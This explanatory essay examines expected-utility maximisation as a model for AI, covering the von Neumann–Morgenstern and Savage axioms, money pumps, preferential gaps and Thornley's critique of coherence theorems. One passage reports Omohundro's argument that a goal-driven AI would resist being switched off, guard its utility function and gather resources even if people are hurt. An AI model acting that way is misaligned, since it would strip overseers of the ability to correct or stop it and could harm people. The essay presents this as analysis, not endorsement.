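# Expected-utility maximisation as a model for AI, and the objection that people do not decide that way

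## What expected-utility maximisation is and what the objection says

Expected-utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent (a person, company or computer program) gives each possible outcome of an option a number, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the highest total. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued for the core idea in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944. Economists made it their standard model of choice under uncertainty, and AI researchers later used it to describe the machines they hoped to build.

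Critics of using expected-utility maximisation as a model for AI object that people do not decide that way. They add that unlikely acts by individuals have changed history, and they expect a machine built on the theory to be too rigid. How far the objection applies depends on what the theory requires of an agent, and in several respects it requires less than critics suppose.

### Outcomes, probabilities and utilities

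An outcome is one way things might turn out, in as much detail as the agent cares about. Its probability is a number from 0 to 1, which theorists often read as the agent's degree of belief, though objective chances would serve as well. Its utility is a number standing for how much the agent prefers it. If an act A can lead to outcomes o₁ to oₙ, its expected utility is

EU(A) = P(o₁) × U(o₁) + P(o₂) × U(o₂) + … + P(oₙ) × U(oₙ)

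where P(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella she stays dry but encumbered, which she rates at 5 whatever the weather. Without it she either gets wet, which she rates at 0, or walks dry and free, which she rates at 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If she instead rates being dry but encumbered at 4, getting wet at 2 and walking dry and free at 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4. The decision therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

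Those gaps come from the agent's attitude to gambles. A gamble (a "lottery" in the technical literature) is an option with several possible outcomes and a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. We can set Cardiff's utility at 1 and Amsterdam's at 0. If she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is 0.75. The number summarises her preferences and need not measure any pleasure she would feel on arrival.

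### One gamble, worked twice

Expected value is the same kind of sum, but of money or some other good instead of utility. Bernoulli's example shows why the two differ. A ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 0.5 × 20,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 10,000 ducats, which is 1,000 more than the price. An agent who maximised expected value would buy it whenever she could raise the money, even if losing would ruin her.

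Suppose instead that the utility of a person's wealth is its natural logarithm. This function is concave, meaning that each extra ducat adds less utility than the one before. A buyer who starts with 10,000 ducats ends with either 1,000 or 21,000, so her expected utility is 0.5 × 6.91 + 0.5 × 9.95 = 8.43. Keeping her 10,000 gives 9.21, so she should refuse. For a buyer who starts with 100,000, accepting gives 11.518 and refusing gives 11.513, so he should accept. The two choices have equal expected utility at a starting wealth of 49,500 ducats.

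| Starting wealth | If the ticket loses | If it wins | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 11,000 | 4,583 | No |
| 100,000 | 91,000 | 111,000 | 101,000 | 100,504 | Yes |

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. Both buyers are risk-averse, since each values the gamble below its expected value, while a risk-neutral agent would value it at its expected value. The difference is 6,417 ducats for the poorer buyer and 496 for the richer one. *Rational Decisions*, Russell and Song's lecture slides from an AI course at Berkeley, calls this difference the insurance premium, because the agent would give up that much to avoid the risk. A person who prefers a sure million dollars to a coin flip for two million therefore does not violate the theory.

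Concave utility does not capture everything people mean by caution. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that someone might value each extra penny as much as the last and still dislike unpredictability, while someone else might value extra money less and less but enjoy the thrill of a bet. The theory can account for some of these cases by including the frustration or the thrill in the outcome. But if an agent cares only about the sums of money, some common patterns of choice fit no utility function.

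### Describing, advising and specifying

Economists have often used the theory to describe or predict behaviour. Philosophers more often use it as a standard for how a rational agent should choose. Engineers also use it to specify how a machine will choose.

Evidence about how people choose bears differently on expected-utility theory as a description, as a standard and as a specification for a machine. If people reliably choose otherwise, the description is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations, but holds that this does not settle how people should choose. The textbook chapter *Preferences and Utility* makes the same distinction. It treats utility theory as a standard for rational agents, based on axioms. It treats prospect theory, a rival model in which people weigh gains and losses from a reference point,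 as a description that has to match experiments. A specification works only if someone can write down the utility function, the machine can use it, and people are content with what the machine then does.

In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, an October 2025 post on a statistics blog, Jessica complains that critics who say people are not rational confuse the theory's descriptive and normative uses. She defends the theory as a benchmark for measuring how far real decisions fall short, and attributes some of the recent hostility towards it to a wish to resist handing every decision to AI. Her defence works well for a researcher studying human judgement. It is less helpful for machines, because there the idealised agent is the thing being built rather than a standard for comparison.

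### Maximising without calculating

An agent can satisfy the formula without using it. Russell and Song give the example of a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses from a lookup table that lists the best move for every position. The program contains no utilities or probabilities, but it plays exactly as a maximiser would.

The same holds for people. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a musician who ruins a performance by trying to compute the expected utility of each note she could play next. Calculation takes time and effort, so stopping to calculate is itself an option with an expected utility, often a low one. Habits and rules of thumb may be efficient ways of maximising. Machines can't do the full calculation either. Another of the book's examples is a robot with opinions about only 50 independent yes-or-no propositions. These can be true or false in 2⁵⁰ combinations,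 about 1.1 quadrillion, and without simplifying assumptions the robot would have to store a probability and a utility for each. Designers therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the next state of the world depends only on the present one.

The criticism that nobody calculates expected utilities in their head is weak, because the pattern of choices is what matters. An AI system may likewise behave like a maximiser with no utility function anywhere in its code, and a system that has one may maximise it poorly.

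### Where the theory enters AI

Expected-utility maximisation enters AI most directly through teaching. Russell and Song present it as a principle that a rational agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility given its knowledge, and Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, derive the same rule from conditions on preferences. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is a closely related idea in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if the reward may depend only on the agent's latest experience, the preferences behind the goal must satisfy the four axioms of expected utility (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence)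 and a fifth about how preferences carry over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from this that a designer who relies on reward alone cannot express a goal that leaves two outcomes incomparable.

In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) wrote that AI researchers aim to construct a "synthetic homo economicus", a machine version of the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. They called the original agent mythical, but suggested that economists' theories of how to design rules and incentives for rational agents might be more relevant to machines than to people, since machines could fit the assumptions of rationality better.

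In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Naudé (2023) expects AI to become more like homo economicus, because engineers can program a machine to detect and correct its errors, whereas people struggle to shed their cognitive biases. He treats utility functions, reward functions and the loss functions of neural networks as equivalents, with a loss being a utility whose sign is reversed. This is too hasty, because a loss function governs how training adjusts a network, and the finished network need not compare its options by that measure or any other.

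His limit comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who held that the theory suits "small worlds", in which an agent can survey the possibilities in advance. In a large world, the agent can't plan for some decisions until they arise. Naudé concluded that expected-utility theory restricts AI to narrow applications such as chatbots and search engines. That description of AI is out of date, since the general-purpose systems of 2026 do more. But their success counts against Savage's view only if they are expected-utility maximisers, and their capability doesn't show that they are.

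### Two meanings of "not utilitarian"

Critics sometimes object that people are "not utilitarian". This can mean that people do not maximise expected utility, or that they do not follow utilitarianism, the moral theory that one should do what produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally.

The confusion goes back to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of modern utilitarianism. They were sympathetic both to the view that only pleasure and pain matter morally and to the view that people are ultimately motivated only by their own pleasure and pain. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that they therefore had little reason to distinguish utility as the thing morality should increase from utility as whatever moves a person to act. Decision theorists today typically use the word in something close to the second sense, as a measure of what an agent prefers.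 Those preferences can be unselfish, so a parent who would die to save a child can be maximising expected utility.

A person can maximise expected utility without being a utilitarian, and the reverse is also possible. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, imagine a man named Bob who wants to eat as many corn fritters as possible and cares about little else. Bob can maximise expected utility perfectly and not be a utilitarian. A sincere utilitarian whose choice between two rescue plans changes with the wording violates expected-utility theory but can still be devoted to everyone's welfare. Nor does the theory provide the total utility that utilitarians want. Two people may rank three holidays, and gambles over them, identically, though one would love the best holiday and the other would find it only the least bad. Their preferences don't fix a common unit, so adding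 their utilities requires a further assumption.

### The objection as three claims

The objection consists of three claims that can be tested against evidence: people violate expected-utility theory, unlikely acts by individuals have decided events, and an AI built on the theory would therefore be too rigid.

Experiments on choice can show whether people violate the theory. A violation is a set of choices that no single assignment of utilities to the outcomes could produce, given consistent probabilities. Evidence that someone is generous, cautious or impulsive is therefore not enough to show a violation.

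A historical act may have been unlikely because few people would have attempted it, or because it had little chance of success. Either kind of act can still maximise expected utility. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian compare a charity that will certainly save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. An agent who counts each life equally, and whose utility rises in proportion to the number saved, chooses the second because its expected utility is 10 lives rather than 1, even though the agent knows it will probably save nobody. A historical act counts against the theory only if the person's own beliefs and values did not support it at the time.

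Findings about how people decide do not by themselves show that an expected-utility maximiser would be rigid. That conclusion also needs the unstated premise that people are adaptable because of the same habits that violate the theory. A maximiser need not be rigid in any ordinary sense, since new evidence changes its probabilities and so the act it prefers. The worry has more force when applied to the utility function, which the standard model holds fixed, and still more if outcomes arise that the function's designer never considered.

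One can also fully accept that people do not maximise expected utility and still think the model suits machines. Human choice seems to be a process that unfolds over time. In decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, a person's attention shifts between the possible payoffs of each option, and support for the options builds up until one crosses a threshold and the person acts. Under time pressure the threshold drops and the status quo tends to win. A fixed utility function describes this process poorly, but on this view its being fixed is much of the reason it suits a designed machine. A designer may want a machine that has stable preferences, behaves predictably and cannot be exploited with a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

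That position is more convincing about how people decide than about how machines should be designed. People with inconsistent preferences seldom lose their savings to money pumps, perhaps because they turn down bets that look too clever, so protection against money pumps may matter less than it seems. A machine that maximises a badly chosen utility function will also consistently pursue something its designer does not want. And a machine meant to serve people has to work out what they want, often from their choices. If it models them with a fixed utility function, it will misunderstand them, because the theory fits people poorly, which seemed harmless when the theory was only about machines.

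## What the axioms require and what a utility function can describe

Early in the twentieth century the ordinalists, a group of economists that included Vilfredo Pareto, doubted that numerical utilities meant anything. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out their reasoning. If a man takes tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we learn only the order of his preferences. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and milk fit his choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

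A ranking of outcomes is not enough to calculate expected utilities. In the umbrella example, changing the utilities reversed the walker's decision even though their order stayed the same.

Frank Ramsey found a way round this in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. They looked at how people choose between gambles as well as between guaranteed outcomes.

### Building a scale from choices

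The traveller choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, so we set their utilities at 1 and 0. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that leads to Cardiff with probability p and otherwise to Amsterdam. She takes Bangkok at p = 0.5 and the gamble at p = 0.9. Somewhere between these probabilities she is indifferent, in her case at p = 0.75. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so Bangkok's utility is also 0.75.

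The same method assigns utilities to outcomes better than Cardiff or worse than Amsterdam. Suppose she prefers Dublin to Cardiff, and finds Cardiff exactly as good as an even chance of Dublin or Amsterdam. Then 1 = 0.5 × U(Dublin) + 0.5 × 0, so Dublin's utility is 2. If she finds Amsterdam exactly as good as an even chance of Cardiff or Essen, then 0 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × U(Essen), so Essen's utility is −1.

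The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have been at 4, still three-quarters of the way up. Each new utility is four times the old one, plus one. Any two scales for the same preferences are related by U′ = aU + b, where a is positive and b is any number. Switching between them changes no decision, because it stretches and shifts every option's expected utility in the same way.

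Temperature works like this too. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so calling one twice as hot as the other is meaningless. Calling Dublin twice as good as Cardiff is meaningless for the same reason, since their utilities on the second scale are 9 and 5. Ratios between gaps are the same on both scales, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either one.

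The procedure assumes that the traveller ranks gambles by expected utility, and it infers her utilities from her choices. This is reasonable, since scientists measure many things they cannot observe directly through their assumed relation to things they can. But the method would fail if someone ranked Bangkok between the other two cities and still preferred it to every gamble on them, because no p would then give Bangkok's utility. The axioms are the conditions under which the method always works.

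### The four axioms

Let A ≽ B mean that the agent finds A at least as good as B, and let A ~ B mean that she finds them equally good. Let pA + (1 − p)C stand for a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C may be outcomes or gambles.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two options or finds them equally good | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
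| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into A and B, in the same proportion, does not change their order | If A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and p |

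The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone torn between becoming a dancer and becoming a doctor in a remote region. She may violate completeness, because she thinks neither career is better but doesn't think they are equally good. This is called a preferential gap. Whether such gaps are possible depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, and on that view she satisfies completeness as soon as she has to pick. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and many of them deny that a rational person must have a judgement about every pair of options. Most decision theorists still require that she be able to fill her gaps without violating the other axioms.

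*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a character called Maurice, whose preferences violate transitivity. He prefers Rome to the mountains because the mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers the mountains to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. A utility function would have to give the preferred option in each pair a higher number, which is impossible when the preferences run in a circle. The usual objection to such preferences is that they expose him to a money pump.

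Many people reject continuity when they hear an example. They say that no chance of death, however small, would be worth accepting for $10. If they mean it, a gamble between death and $10 is worse than leaving things as they are at any chance of death above zero, and better at zero, so no probability makes the two equal. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, so their behaviour fits the axiom better than their stated opinion does. Some philosophers have dropped continuity to give avoiding catastrophe priority over ordinary gains in climate policy.

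A standard example against independence is a parent with one theatre ticket and two children. The parent thinks it equally good for either child to have the ticket, but would rather toss a coin than give it to one of them outright. This preference violates independence because, if the two outcomes are equally good, replacing one with the other in half the cases should make no difference, so the coin toss should be exactly as good as giving the ticket to either child. The best-known violations are the choices people make between gambles that the French economist Allais devised in 1953.

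The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the overall probabilities of a gamble, not how many stages it has. A gambler who prefers two spins to one for the suspense would violate this assumption.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the agent always ranks gambles by the expected value of a single utility function. They also proved that only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary.

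Suppose the traveller is offered an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. She finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 0.75 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so independence lets us replace Bangkok with that gamble without making the whole offer better or worse. She then faces only Cardiff and Amsterdam, with a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of Cardiff. Substitutions like this reduce any gamble on the three cities to a single chance of Cardiff, and she prefers the gamble with the larger chance. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, so consistent preferences are enough to make her an expected-utility maximiser.

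### Getting the probabilities from preferences too

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers gambles whose probabilities are given, as in roulette. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has to estimate the probabilities herself. She may have weather records, but she has to judge how reliable they are and how far they apply to that day.

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) covers choices in which no probabilities are given. An act, his term for an option, assigns an outcome to each state of the world, such as a miserable walk if it rains and a comfortable one if it doesn't. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, they determine a single probability function, which represents her beliefs, and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. She ranks acts by their expected utility under these two functions.

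Preferences between bets can reveal beliefs. If the mountaineer would rather bet on clear skies than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize, she thinks clear skies are more likely than heads. We can estimate her probability for clear skies by using more coin tosses. Three tosses of a fair coin have eight equally likely results. If she prefers betting on clear skies to betting on five of those results, but prefers betting on six of them to betting on clear skies, her probability is between 5/8 and 6/8. More tosses can narrow this range.

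The inference fails if the value of the prize depends on the event. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so an agent's choice between bets with lemonade as the prize reflects both her tastes and her forecast. Savage therefore needs outcomes described in enough detail to have the same value in every state, such as "lemonade in hot weather". But his theorem also requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that provides lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. It is hard to see why a rational agent should have preferences about such an act.

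Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory does not require impossible acts, but under it the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ on which of two events is more likely. A machine that tries to infer people's beliefs and desires purely from their choices may face the same ambiguity.

### What the axioms leave open

The four axioms restrict how preferences fit together, whatever the preferences are about. None of them concerns money, pleasure or self-interest, though critics who call the theory rigid often imagine a selfish, calculating agent.

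A utility function can reflect any circumstance that matters to the person choosing. Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday and then gets an offer of a day's paid work. If she cares only about money, she takes the job. If she gives "paid, promise broken" a utility of 4 and "unpaid, promise kept" a utility of 6, she helps her friend. She might still give a utility of 50 to breaking the promise in order to drive a sick neighbour to hospital. And if the friend releases her from the promise, taking the job no longer breaks it, so taking the job becomes a different outcome and she may give it a utility of 8.

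A utility function can represent altruism and loyalty in the same way, by assigning utility to other people's good fortune or to standing by a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that features of an act can count as features of its outcomes. An agent can treat "I lied" as part of every outcome of her lie, and can mind her own lies more than other people's. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* extends the point to agents who value obeying orders or keeping to their plans. Someone who dislikes abandoning a plan will usually maximise expected utility by following it, until surprising news arrives.

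The axioms rule out only some kinds of preference. Under continuity, an agent can't give one value absolute priority over another, which makes moral rules without exceptions hard to write into a utility function. Completeness means she can't leave a conflict between values unresolved. Independence means she can't value an outcome differently because of what might have happened instead, unless she counts that as part of the outcome.

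The theorem also concerns preferences at a single moment. A man who loves travel at twenty and hates it at sixty can satisfy all four axioms at both ages, with a different utility function each time. The theorem does not support the further assumption that an agent's utility function never changes.

### Whether the theory is empty

The opposite objection is that this freedom lets a utility function describe any behaviour at all. If we assign utility 1 to whatever an agent did at each moment and 0 to everything it could have done instead, the agent has always maximised utility. This works as well for a random-number generator as for a chess champion. But we can assign these utilities only after the agent has acted, and they played no part in producing its behaviour. If calling an AI system a utility maximiser means only that some such function fits its behaviour, the description is true of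 every system and can't help us predict what any of them will do next.

Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, makes a related criticism of economics. He thinks both sides of the debate have confused the claim that people maximise their payoffs (explicit rewards, such as money in a game) with the claim that they maximise their utility. He argues that experiments have refuted the first claim and that no experiment could refute the second.

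His main evidence against payoff maximisation is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. A payoff maximiser would accept the smallest positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer no more. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied the game across cultures, players rarely behaved this way, and their behaviour varied considerably between cultures. They seemed to care about fairness, honour and custom as well as money.

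None of this refutes utility maximisation, because a defender can include fairness in the utilities. Inconsistent choices do not refute it either. Hodgson imagines a diner who orders steak on one visit to a restaurant and fish on another. The steak may have disappointed her, or she may have seen an alarming television report about mad cow disease in between. Similarly, if someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a defender can reply that the Z in the second choice differed slightly from the Z in the third. This reply is always available, because something in the surroundings always changes between two choices.

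Hodgson considers the claim that people maximise utility untestable but not a tautology, because it could be false even though no evidence could show that it was. He accepts that every science needs some untestable assumptions, such as that every event has a cause. But he objects that a theory its supporters have applied to everything from bacteria to bears cannot explain anything specifically human. Saying that an agent acted to maximise its utility tells us nothing specific about the agent or its situation.

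Hodgson is right that some utility function fits. But his argument depends on being free to split Z in two after seeing the choices. A researcher can give up that freedom by stating in advance that the outcomes are sums of money and that nothing else matters, and then a handful of choices can prove her wrong. Hodgson could correctly reply that they refute only her statement about outcomes, not utility maximisation. But scientists nearly always test a theory together with auxiliary assumptions, and they can judge a change to those assumptions by what else it predicts. If mad cow disease explains the switch to fish, the diner should also avoid beef in other restaurants and return to steak when the scare is over.

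The charge that the theory is empty is also hard to combine with the objection that people do not decide this way. If the theory fits any behaviour, experiments on people can't count against it. A critic can therefore make both complaints only about different versions of the theory.

### Deciding what counts as the same outcome

The theory rules out patterns of choice only once we decide when two outcomes count as the same. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one. When offered only the small and medium slices, she takes the small one. If outcomes are described only by the size of the slice, no utility function fits both choices, because the first requires U(medium) > U(small) and the second requires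 the reverse.

The guest, however, is being polite and never takes the largest slice. If we describe the slices by rank, she takes the second-largest both times, and a function that gives the highest utility to taking the second-largest slice fits both choices. The new description is justified because it also predicts which slice she will take when there are four.

In Sen's other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She has learned something about the host from the second invitation, so tea at his house is no longer the same prospect.

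The parent with the theatre ticket also becomes consistent if "my son has the ticket after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "my son has the ticket because I picked him". This redescription has a greater drawback, because to measure the utility of the first outcome we would have to offer it for certain, and nobody can guarantee in advance that the son will win a fair toss. Savage's example of hot-weather lemonade on a cold day raises the same difficulty.

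We can even break Maurice's circle by treating staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of going to the mountains as different options. Only the second seems cowardly to him, so the distinction is reasonable. But the same device would excuse someone whose preferences ran in a circle for no reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that without a principled limit on redescription, the theory is vacuous as a standard of rationality. *What We Choose, What We Prefer*, a 2018 paper in *Synthese*, likewise holds that an account of what people choose must allow for violations of the axioms.

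Philosophers disagree about where the limit should be. Some would allow a distinction between outcomes only if it is reasonable to care about it, and some prefer whichever description best combines simplicity with fit to the agent's other preferences. Others accept that every agent fits the theory and use it only to organise what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires. Baccelli and Mongin want anyone who redescribes an outcome to develop the idea into a proper theory and then check whether the axioms still hold. The polite guest passes this test only imperfectly, because the axioms hold but still do so trivially. Allais's choices fail it, because theories of regret and disappointment either keep the independence axiom or reproduce the choices, but never both.

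In a blog post on their paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz favours keeping the simple rule and putting the restrictions on the utility function instead. He grants that defining utility over material goods alone and making the rule more complicated may be more convenient for some purposes, but regrets that both projects are called expected utility theory. The shared name explains some of the disagreement about whether people violate the theory, because a psychologist who counts only money will find violations in choices that a philosopher who also counts regret considers consistent with it.

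Someone interpreting behaviour can choose a description that fits it afterwards, but the designer of a machine that maximises a written utility function has to choose the description beforehand. If that description includes the size of the slice the machine takes but not which other slices were on the plate, no assignment of utilities will make the machine polite.

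## Whether a capable AI must maximise expected utility

Some writers on AI argue that any sufficiently capable AI will come to act as an expected-utility maximiser, whether or not its designers gave it a utility function. If they are right, evidence about how people decide has little bearing on what advanced machines will be like.

### The exploitation argument

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, asks why an AI should care about a formula just because academics like it. The usual answer is that an agent that departs from the formula will lose things it values:

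1. An agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser is open to a money pump.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will not be open to one.
3. So a sufficiently capable AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser.

Omohundro (2009) defends the second premise in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk. Competitors in markets and in nature push one another towards rationality by exploiting inconsistencies, but this competition removes only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. An AI that can rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and repair each one, unless the repair took too many resources. Omohundro expected the same pressure on any architecture, from neural networks to theorem provers.

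He concluded from this that a robot whose only goal is to win chess games will resist being switched off, because it can't win any once it is off. He also concluded that it will guard its utility function against changes and gather resources, even if people get hurt.

### A money pump with prices

*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with a dean who has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because she would give up $500 for each step up in rank. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up.

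She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. She could lose money this way even without a dean. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who keeps driving from one to the next until the fuel runs out.

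A candidate who knew the dean's plan would refuse the second swap. She would foresee that if she accepted it, she would pay for the third as well and end up with A, $60 poorer. She would rather keep C, which she prefers to A, and lose only $20.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to go away and leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer a free swap of A for B, and if she refuses that, a free swap of A for C. She would accept the last offer, since she prefers C to A. The second offer would therefore be a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20, and she prefers A to B by more than $20. Because she looks ahead, she pays $20 to keep a contract she already had.

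This is a good argument against circular preferences. But premise 1 covers every departure from expected-utility maximisation, and an agent can depart from it without having circular preferences.

### What the cited theorems prove

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to support premise 1. These supposedly prove that an agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses a money pump with pizza slices, which costs the agent a penny, to suggest that a theorem of this kind might be provable.

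In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that people had cited and concluded that none establishes premise 1.

| Theorem | Content | Why it does not establish premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent ranks gambles by expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms | It involves no trades or losses |
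| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results that also derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences | They involve no trades or losses |
| Dutch book | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability; a companion result covers how it updates them | It restricts beliefs and leaves preferences free |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It restricts beliefs and leaves preferences free |
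| Complete class | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it does concern dominated strategies. But it assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, so it can't show that a capable agent must be able to. In 2007, Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone, but Thornley found that this derivation overlooks completeness and continuity.

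Some commenters on Thornley's post thought his definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. One pointed out that every theorem has conditions and that no plain-English summary lists them all, then proved a small theorem about an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If no round trip ever costs this agent money overall, and it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from 2 to 3, then it will demand payment to move from 3 back to 1. Otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only circular preferences. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move.

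By the end they agreed about the mathematics but not about the name. The commenter is right that a theorem that assumes completeness can still deserve the name. But changing the name doesn't make premise 1 true, because the premise covers all agents, including those that cannot compare every pair of options.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent can have a preferential gap even though it must always choose something. Thornley distinguishes a gap from indifference by improving one of the options slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills would prefer either pot if it held one more dollar. She has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album if she prefers neither, and would still prefer neither if the egg came with an extra dollar. No utility function can represent these preferences, because having no preference between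 the egg and the album would require them to have the same utility, and the egg plus a dollar would then have a higher utility than the album.

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997. The woman starts with the egg. A trader offers to swap it for the album, and then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she may accept both and end up with the egg she started with and one dollar less.

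Unlike the candidate in the dean's office, the woman could refuse at either step without acting against her preferences. Thornley proposes that such an agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg, she will not accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album, which she likes no less.

The policy would harm her if it sometimes forced her to act against a preference. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y, and the policy forbids X because X is worse than A. This hurts her only if she prefers X to Y. But then Y is also worse than A, so if she had known she would face this choice, she would have taken A. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming and that she can reason backwards from them. An agent that doesn't know which offers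 are coming may still lose money, but then we can blame its ignorance instead of its preferences.

Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they fail if completeness fails. That is true of the axioms at full strength, but the dean's pump does not need completeness. Neither does Gustafsson's pump against an agent that prefers one option to another but reverses that preference when we mix the same third option into both. Even an agent with incomplete preferences therefore has a reason to avoid the crudest inconsistencies.

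### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson had already conceded that Chang's pump is a poor way to make money, because the trader may end up merely exchanging the album for the egg. He designed another that compels the agent at the crucial step. With Thornley's objects, the woman starts with the egg and knows that the trader will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep the egg for a payment of $1.
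2. Keep the egg for a payment of $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album less a dollar.

If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg for free. Suppose a dollar or two would not settle her choice between the egg and the album. Suppose also that she is cautious, in that she never refuses a sure thing when refusing might leave her with something worse and can't leave her with anything she prefers.

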